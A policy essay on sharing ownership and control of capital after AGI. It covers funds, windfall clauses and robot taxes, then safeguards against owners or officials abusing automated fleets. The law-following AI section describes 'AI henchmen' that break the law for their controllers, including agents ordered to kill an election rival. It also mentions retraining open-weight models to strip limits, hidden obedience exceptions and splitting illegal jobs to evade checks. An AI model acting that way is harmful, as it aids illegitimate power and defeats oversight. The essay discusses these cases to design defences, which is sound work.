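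A share in a company usually combines a claim on profits with a vote on who runs the company, but people can have one without the other. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for an automated economy by how much control over capital they would give people. With a basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and people influence companies only by electing the politicians who regulate them. A social wealth fund also gives the government votes as a shareholder. With "universal basic capital", people own shares themselves.

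Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and the owners of capital receive 35% of it, or $10.5 trillion. A fund that owned a fifth of all capital would receive $2.1 trillion, or about $6,200 for each of 340 million people. If the owners' share rose to 60%, as it might if machines could easily replace workers, the fund would receive about $10,600 per person. These are upper limits, because some of the money has to go to replacing worn-out machines and paying taxes. If half went to these, the dividends would be about $3,100 and $5,300.

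A government could deliver the same $6,200 in several ways, with very different effects on control.

| Arrangement | Who votes the shares | Who can stop the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | Private owners | The legislature |
| Public fund | The fund's managers | The legislature |
| Voting shares for each resident | The residents | Company boards |
| Non-voting shares for each resident | The other shareholders | Company boards |

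If the only delivery company serving a town stopped carrying parcels for a local newspaper, a reader with a dividend could drive to another town to buy the paper, but couldn't make the company reverse its decision. Even a reader with voting shares would have only about one vote in 1.7 billion, since 340 million residents would share a fifth of the votes equally.

Income gives people some power. A family of four receiving $24,800 a year could turn down a bad job, join a boycott or donate to a campaign, but only while the payments continued. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that a basic income could keep everyone comfortable, but warns that differences in power might still become permanent.

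### A promise to donate enormous profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The rate depends on a company's profits as a share of world output.

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
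| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. In total it owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

Companies might agree to this because the promise costs little when they make it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate today's expected cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of such profits. Their stated assumptions give closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a company that hopes to earn trillions. The clause also needs no political majority, and it could send money to countries that have no AI companies to tax.

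The thresholds are very high, however. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a robot company that earned $1.2 trillion a year would owe about $11 billion, or $1.30 for each person in the world. A company could also try to avoid the higher rates by splitting up. If the $5 trillion company in the example became ten equal firms, and the clause treated them separately, they would owe $23 billion in total instead of $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies may look for loopholes and that careful drafting would only partly solve the problem.

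The clause would not change who controls the company. Its shareholders would keep all their votes, and separate organisations would decide how to spend the donations. One criterion for designing those organisations is that AI developers should feel comfortable signing up.

### What Norwegians and Alaskans get from their funds

The returns from Norway's oil fund help pay for public services instead of going to citizens as cheques. The welfare state has come to depend on them completely, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026). The fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. These rules stop Norwegian politicians from using the fund to run companies at home, but they also prevent it from giving Norwegians a say over the robots in their own ports and warehouses.

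The fund does vote on what foreign companies do. In November 2025 it opposed Musk's pay award at Tesla, where it was the sixth-largest outside investor and Musk had 15.3% of the votes, according to Reuters' *Norwegian opposition complicates Musk's path to $1 trillion pay deal* (2025). But the fund held just over 1% of Tesla (Manifest's *Tesla Trillion*), and the award passed with 77% of the vote (PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*). Even a fund with a fifth of the votes would have lost by 62% to 38% if 77% of the other votes had still favored the award.

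Politicians can also change what the fund does with its shares. In 2025 the fund excluded the American machine maker Caterpillar because of the company's role in Israel's warfare. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg then suspended the work of the fund's ethics council, according to *Johansen har klare krav til nye regler for oljefondet* (Dingsøyr, 2026). ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, notes in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that under temporary rules the fund can't exclude any company on ethical grounds. In October 2026 an expert committee recommended giving the central bank, which manages the fund, more responsibility for following up on companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

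An elected government is entitled to change such rules. But Tollersrud asks whether Norway can still maintain high ethical standards when it needs the returns so badly. A country that lived on dividends from robot companies would face the same question whenever a profitable company misused its machines.

Alaska's fund pays residents directly. It held $83 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), or about $112,000 per resident, and paid a $1,000 dividend that year. A formula tied to the fund's investment performance used to set the dividend. In 2016, during a budget crisis caused by low oil prices, the governor cut an expected dividend of about $2,052 to $1,022. The state's supreme court later confirmed that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year (McCabe, *How does the PFD belong to you?*).

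Politicians have bargained over the dividend every year since. In April 2026 a committee of the state House proposed about $3,800, while Senate leaders wanted $1,000 and preferred to spend unexpected revenue on repairing schools and other state buildings (KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026)). Residents got $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

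Alaska is good evidence for the objection that governments can cut payments. The state constitution protects the money in the Alaska Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid to residents. Still, the state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, so voters seem better able to keep the dividend than to prevent cuts to it. Residents also benefit from the money the legislature keeps, since the fund pays for most of the state's general spending. The president of the state Senate argued that Alaska would otherwise need an income or sales tax, according to KMXT. But cuts to the dividend hurt poor residents most.

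### A public stake in AI companies

Norway and Alaska started their funds with oil money. The US government has large debts instead, so it would have to tax, borrow or take shares to build a fund. Several proposals from 2026 favour taking shares in AI companies.

In April, OpenAI published policy ideas that included robot taxes and a public wealth fund (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and leaves open how to start the fund. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year.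 If they issued new shares for this, the fund would own 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975^10) and half after about 27. Whether that would limit the power of companies like OpenAI depends on whether the shares carry votes and who casts them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At around 5%, the company proposes allowing existing government-backed savings accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would consider basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing ownership. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

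Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, introduced in June 2026, goes much further and explicitly aims at control. The largest AI companies would hand half their stock to a public fund in a one-off tax. Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the bill would also give the government seats on company boards, and companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

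The bill covers AI companies, so it would affect AI software more directly than robots. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. Amazon might then have to argue with officials over which part owns the software that directs its warehouse robots.

If the commission decided by majority, four people could cast half the votes at every large AI company. Those votes might stop a company from abusing its position, but they would also give the four, or a president who could influence them, more reach than any chief executive has now. Competition could suffer too, since a fund that owns half of every AI company gains little when one of them takes customers from another.

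A government that owns shares in companies also has a financial reason to protect them. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The US government is already the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with a 10% stake (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). Trump administration officials have discussed taking stakes in AI companies as well, either for a public fund or for individual "Trump Accounts" (eWeek, *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*).

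### Can a fund be independent, or should people hold the shares?

One response to the danger of state power is to make a fund's managers independent, give them long terms, publish their votes and limit how much of any company the fund may own. Sweden has long divided its public pension reserves among several funds, so no single board controls all the money. Each of these protections has a drawback. For example, Norway's 10% limit prevents its fund from dominating companies, but also from overruling someone like Musk. A government can also usually change the rules that make a fund independent, as Stoltenberg's suspension of the ethics council showed.

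The other reply is to give the shares to individuals. No official could then vote them all, and a government that wanted the dividends back would have to take people's property instead of trimming a budget. Trammell and Ho note that people could in principle buy shares with a basic income, but some would save too little or invest badly. They add that widespread ownership also protects people who own no shares, which is a better reason for the government to hand out capital directly. If a few owners of self-replicating drones could otherwise dominate everyone, a family that spent all its income would still be safer because its neighbours owned shares.

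Small shareholders in the United States vote only about 30% of their shares, though, so if residents together held a fifth of a company, they might vote only 6% of its shares. They could use more of their votes by assigning them to an association they trusted, much as workers let a union bargain for them.

People given shares might also sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and wealthy investors ended up in control. A ban on selling would prevent this, but a family that needed money for an operation couldn't use its most valuable asset.

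### Shares for employees

Freeman prefers to spread ownership through employers. Workers could own shares through a trust, buy them at a discount, receive stock options, or receive part of the profits as pay. According to IZA World of Labor, firms that give workers such a stake perform better on average because people work harder and smarter. Examples of such firms include the British retailer John Lewis, the Spanish group of cooperatives Mondragon, and Google.

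These companies give their workers very different amounts of control. In Mondragon's cooperatives, each worker-member has one vote. In the most common American employee-ownership plan, a trust holds the shares. Unless the company is listed on a stock exchange, the plan only has to let workers vote on major events such as mergers, and a trustee usually elects the board. Profit-sharing gives workers no votes, and neither do the shares that many Google employees receive in its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have special shares that give them about half of Alphabet's votes.

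Automation creates another problem by reducing the number of employees. Suppose the 1,000 workers at a warehouse company own shares worth $90 million, or $90,000 each. Robots then replace 950 of them, who must sell their shares back to the trust when they leave. Once the trust has paid them, the remaining 50 workers own the whole stake, and the other 950 have some savings but no vote and no claim on future profits from the robots.

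Freeman accepts that employee ownership isn't enough, and would add pension funds, mutual funds and public wealth funds. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* also argues for making displaced workers owners of the machines that replaced them. Letting workers keep their shares after leaving would solve part of the problem, but it wouldn't help people who never got a job.

Workers can also gain a say over automation without an ownership stake. For example, the American dockworkers' contract limits which machines employers may install.

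### Assets before automation

Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that timing matters most. They object that a basic income or a windfall clause would take effect only after a few owners had become extremely rich. By then, those owners might be powerful enough to avoid paying, and everyone else too weak to make them. Huang and Manning therefore favour "predistribution", which means spreading skills, technology and capital before inequality grows. They accept that a basic income could do this too if it came early enough.

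Some proponents of broader ownership cite the GI Bill of 1944 as a precedent. It gave American veterans access to education, home loans and business loans. For AI, they suggest training, affordable tools, a basic allowance of computing power and public wealth funds. Under one proposal, a trucking company could hand over some of its shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and the drivers those trucks replace would receive some of the shares. The government has a strong bargaining position before it grants permission, because the company can't start without approval.

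The argument about timing is persuasive, since people can demand more while employers and governments still need them. Training is less convincing as a lasting solution, because a skill loses its value if machines learn it too. Huang and Manning reply that even people who didn't work could own AI assets or delegate work to them. A computing allowance would help with this, but a person with an AI model and no robots still couldn't move a parcel. The truck drivers would also get little say from their shares unless they held a large stake or voted together.

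Trammell and Ho describe a much stronger form of control, in which the owner of a machine could shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then switch off some robots, much as workers go on strike. If residents controlled the switches on 30% of a port's cranes, they could bargain even without a seat on the board. Trammell and Ho call the risks immense and offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go. Hackers might seize the switches, and one angry resident could interrupt a hospital's supplies. The company that wrote the robots' software might also be able to bypass the switches.

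### Taxes on robots and capital

Economists usually advise governments to tax income rather than machines, because a tax on machines makes production less efficient and leaves less to share. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found a temporary exception. In their model, robots replace workers who do routine jobs and make other workers more productive. The government can tax people based on what they earn, but not on the kind of job they do. A robot tax helps by slowing the replacement of routine workers, which supports their wages.

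In the model, the best robot tax is positive while routine workers who can no longer change occupation are still working. It falls to zero once they retire, because younger people have been able to choose other work and the tax would only reduce output.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used American evidence to estimate a similarly modest best tax rate, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Their formula depends mainly on how robots affect wages at different income levels and how strongly firms respond to the tax. They also showed that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

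A 3.7% robot tax would hardly slow automation. Ignoring interest, a $100,000 robot that saves $25,000 a year for five years gives its buyer a gain of $25,000, which the tax would reduce to $21,300. A 30% tax would exceed the gain, so no one would buy the robot, society would lose the $25,000, and the government would collect nothing. The objection that taxes prevent useful automation therefore applies mainly to high robot taxes.

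Low robot taxes also raise little money. If the 38,500 industrial robots that American factories installed in 2025 had cost $100,000 each, a 3.7% tax would have raised $142 million, or 42 cents per resident. A government that wanted to pay everyone thousands of dollars would have to tax profits or capital more broadly.

Neither study counts harm from concentrated power. If each additional robot helped its owner dominate a region, a higher tax could be justified, but it would be a clumsy remedy. A dominant company can pay the tax and keep its position, while a small competitor might give up.

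Robots are also hard to define, since much of the automation is in software. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a charge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. This would work best where companies buy their AI from others. If a company ran its own model on its own robots, there would be no sale to tax, so the government would need another way to measure the company's AI use.

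High taxes could drive companies abroad. Norway taxes oil at 78%, as Huang and Manning note, and companies still drill there, but an oil field can't move. A software company can shift its profits to another country, and a factory owner can build the next plant elsewhere. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund or an individual shareholder would keep receiving dividends after such a move. Delivery vans and warehouses have to be near their customers, so a government could tax automated delivery more easily than the software behind it, unless the software supplier took most of the profit through licence fees paid to a company abroad.

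## What could stop owners or officials from abusing automated production?

Even if every resident owned shares in the robots, someone would still give them orders. Other safeguards limit what that person can order the robots to do, whether a company or a government owns them. Few of these safeguards exist in law for automated fleets, and several protect people from owners by giving officials more power.

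| Safeguard | Abuse it should prevent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | A leader uses machines for crimes that staff or soldiers would refuse to commit | Policy at some AI companies, but no general legal duty |
| Approval by several people | One person stops or redirects a whole fleet | Long-standing for nuclear launch crews, voluntary for robot fleets |
| Records open to courts and legislatures | A controller uses a fleet in secret | EU rules on safety records |
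| Whistleblower protection | Insiders stay silent out of fear | A narrow Californian law and several federal bills |
| Limits on emergency powers | A temporary takeover becomes permanent | General laws on emergencies |
| Several suppliers | One supplier threatens to stop a vital service | Buyers mostly decide case by case |

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A leader who wants something illegal done usually needs other people to do it, and some of them refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders too. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their boss and they expect to get away with it. In one scenario, a president secretly orders military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's self-driving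 campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

Fines and lawsuits give companies a reason to avoid using AI agents that would break the law for them, but legal immunity often protects governments and their officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want anyone who deploys an AI agent in high-stakes work to show beforehand that it follows the law. They would start with the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would let agents take some legal risk because the law is often unclear. They doubt that the market would produce such agents on its own, because some customers would prefer an AI that cuts legal corners for them.

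Laws written for people don't always work well for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an act can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions and written reasoning. Courts could also ignore intent and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

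A more serious weakness of law-following AI is that abuse can be legal. A carrier that stops serving a town whose council opposed its tax break may not be breaking any law, and a government with a large enough majority can change the law before it gives the order. Law-following AI therefore protects better against a coup than against economic pressure.

A robot that lifts a crate can't detect whether the crate is stolen, so the check for illegal use has to be in the planning software, which has information about the whole job. An owner or official could still evade the check by dividing an illegal job among several systems, so that none has enough information to detect the crime and refuse.

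Some AI developers already have rules that limit what their models may do. In 2025, OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's discouraged Claude from illegal activity, though O'Keefe and colleagues found it unclear how well the models followed these rules. In January 2026, Anthropic added a ban on helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. But its rules don't fully cover some models that Anthropic trains for special uses, and anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can try to remove its limits.

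*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it essential to verify, before AI agents receive government power, that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. Testers can try thousands of unlawful orders, but they can't yet rule out a hidden exception that would make an agent follow such orders from one particular person.

### Several keys for dangerous commands

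A fleet's software could also require several people to approve a dangerous command, such as stopping every crane in a port. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of going along with an abusive command and a 90% chance of being reachable in a real emergency.

| Who must approve | Abusive command succeeds | Emergency command succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 90% |
| Three of five people | 0.9% | 99% |
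| All five people | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is better in both respects than relying on one person. But the calculation assumes the keyholders decide independently. If the chief executive appoints all five and can dismiss them, they may do as they're told.

Two officers in an American missile crew must act together to launch a nuclear weapon, but the president alone can give the order. The two-officer rule therefore protects against a rogue officer but not against a rogue president. To guard against abuse by those in command, a similar rule for armed robots would have to require approval from at least one person outside the chain of command, perhaps in a court or the legislature.

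Rare changes, such as deploying armed robots domestically or updating the software that determines whom they obey, could require several approvals. This would be more practical than asking a judge to approve every movement, which would be too slow. Most updates to a delivery fleet could go ahead as usual.

Recent American proposals focus on keeping a human involved in the use of force. A provision in the Senate's annual defence bill would keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such rules would give a human the chance to refuse, but one loyal officer could still approve every use of force.

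### What the rules for robots already cover

Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, EU and British rules for conventional robots, driverless vehicles and software agents, and judged how well they cover 12 kinds of risk. They found a significant lack of rules on power concentration, job losses and inequality for all three technologies. Physical safety and privacy were among the areas with the strongest rules.

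The EU's Machinery Regulation bars machines from acting beyond their defined task and area of movement. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a vehicle drives itself. These rules protect people near the machines, but a fleet that meets them could still give its owner control over a region's food supply.

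Some gaps in the safety rules also affect who holds power. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be correctable at all times, but Perlo and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to do this, or whether the user, the government or a private overseer should monitor the machines. Whoever can correct a machine remotely can probably stop it too. Responsibility is unclear when one company makes a robot, another updates its software and a third runs it, so a town that lost its deliveries might not know whom to sue. There is also no settled policy on whether robots may build other robots, which would matter in an industrial explosion.

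The review discusses remedies for concentration itself only briefly, suggesting targeted taxes as one possibility. It also leaves out China, whose rules cover the most factory robots, and focuses on civilian machines, though the rules for armies and police matter most for preventing a coup.

### Records and whistleblowers

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory, though a company could comply with both by keeping the data for a year. A bigger limitation is that these records can be used to explain why a robot hit someone, but they needn't show who told a fleet to avoid a district. Identifying that person would require a log of every fleet-wide command, including who gave it and under what legal authority.

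An operator could keep such a log private and still make it hard to falsify. Each night, the operator's software would compute a short code from the day's entries and send it to a court. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer produce the same code. The court would need to read the log only if a dispute arose. This method can't detect a command that nobody recorded, so inspectors would also have to compare the log with what the machines did.

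Legislatures need access too, and governments don't always want to give it. In August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). A Senate bill would make the defence secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If these reports went only to the Pentagon, they would help it supervise companies but wouldn't help Congress supervise the Pentagon.

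Employees may know what the records leave out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many dangerous uses of AI aren't illegal yet.

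California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who report a risk only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A federal bill from May 2025 would protect AI employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 senators proposed an amendment to the defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

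The federal standard is much better, but it may still miss early signs of a power grab. An engineer might discover that an update makes a delivery fleet obey one executive personally. If nobody had misused the fleet yet, the engineer could struggle to show a specific danger.

Whistleblower protection can partly make up for an automated company having fewer employees who could report abuse. If only three people knew about an illegal plan, and protection raised each one's chance of reporting it from 5% to 20%, the chance of at least one report would rise from 14% to 49%. But protection won't help once an executive can carry out the plan with AI alone, because no employee will be involved who could report it.

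### Limits on emergency powers

Governments often have the strongest case for taking over machines during an emergency, which is also when they have the most room to abuse them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of members of parliament demand it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the building voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops could have stopped the vote, but many were reluctant to use force, whereas robots that followed orders might have sealed the building in time.

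American law makes a national emergency hard to end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019. Some members of Congress have proposed ending emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approves them. France already requires parliamentary approval for any state of emergency longer than 12 days.

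A time limit on emergency seizures might not be enough to protect automated firms. When President Truman had to return the steel mills he seized in 1952, the owners got back the same mills. But a government that held a robot fleet for 30 days could change its software so that the machines kept obeying officials after the owners got them back. An emergency law could therefore let officials tell the fleet what to deliver but forbid them to change whom it obeys. Independent experts would have to check the software when the emergency ended.

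### Buying from several suppliers

In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Ten years later, Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first flight with a crew, and its two astronauts eventually came home in a SpaceX capsule. With Boeing's capsule out of service, NASA had only one American supplier. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk threatened to withdraw SpaceX's capsule, then backed down within hours.

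A second supplier protects the buyer only if its product works when needed. A procurement rule for ports or food warehouses could require the operator to show once a year that it can keep essential goods moving without any one of its suppliers. The rule would have to cover software too, because robots from three manufacturers could all depend on the same AI model. Compliance would raise costs, since the operator would have to train staff and keep spare parts for several systems.

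A government may find it harder to treat suppliers equally if it owns part of one. In June 2026 a Senate panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's ownership stakes in private companies, along with an oversight board and briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Those safeguards could make favouritism easier to spot.

### Who restrains the government?

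The main difficulty is that most of these safeguards need a government to enforce them. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. An official who can demand a change to a fleet's software for safety reasons might also demand one that serves the ruling party.

A draft Senate bill reported in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models could stop a reckless company, but an administration could also use it to threaten a company that refused to help with surveillance, and fewer state rules would remain as a backup.

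If the government instead leaves companies alone, voters can't remove the head of a private robot company as they could a president, and customers can't easily leave if the company has no competitors. Voluntary promises don't solve this, because a company can usually abandon a promise it regrets. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of advanced models on 29 September 2026, while Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

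A government could reduce the conflict by splitting its own powers. An inspector could examine a company's software but not change it. A separate regulator could order a dangerous fleet to stop, but would have to justify the order in court within days. Neither could tell the fleet what to do instead. An administration that wanted to misuse the fleet would then have to win over several bodies. This is slower than giving one agency all the powers, and it fails if one leader controls every appointment.

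### Many owners, public control or divided control?

If automated production has many owners, people can easily refuse any one of them, but more people also have the means to do harm. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentration could reduce some dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

For robots, the comparison depends on how much damage one owner can do. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of attacking with its whole fleet.

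| | 10,000 equal owners | 3 equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all robots per owner | 0.01% | 33% |
| Expected attacks | 10 a year | 1 in about 330 years |
| Expected share of robots misused per year | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The expected share of robots used in an attack is the same, but police could probably deal with an attack by 0.01% of them, while an attack by a third might defeat the state. Spreading ownership of vans and warehouse robots among many people therefore seems safer. This doesn't hold for an AI model that could help one person kill millions, because a small owner could do as much damage as a large one.

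Public control lets voters replace the people in charge, but it also gives control of the machines to a government that already commands the police and the army. It is therefore most dangerous where people need protection from their government, and safest where courts and elections are already strong.

One compromise is to divide control among several parties. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Stead and Hobbs note that generals and senior officials have always been a check on heads of state, and divided control could partly replace that check. It seems best for armed robots and for the software that runs essential services. Its main drawbacks are delay and the risk of deadlock.

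### Sharing access between countries

Safeguards inside one country do little to protect people elsewhere who depend on its machines. 80,000 Hours proposes building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries can run advanced AI. But an export ban could stop a host country from replacing its chips, because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. To keep its access in a dispute, the host country would need to own the chips, hold copies of the models and employ people who could run them without foreign help.

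Countries could also promise to share robots or the goods robots make, but a similar effort with Covid-19 vaccines fell short. Covax, which distributed vaccines to poorer countries, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half, partly because rich countries had bought supplies in advance and India restricted exports. A plan for robots would need early, prepaid orders, factories in several countries, and penalties for governments that blocked shipments.

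Sharing the technology would be harder still. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required deep-sea mining companies to share their technology with poorer countries. Rich countries objected, a 1994 agreement removed the requirement, and the United States never joined the convention. A treaty on sharing robot designs would need to offer the leading countries something in return, such as minerals or access to markets.

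In Chips for Peace (2024), O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The proposal is modeled on nuclear agreements, under which countries get help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy if they give up weapons and admit inspectors. Inspectors could count chips and robots much as they count nuclear fuel. But the same delivery vans can carry groceries or ammunition, so inspectors would also need to see the fleet's software and orders, which few governments would let foreigners read.
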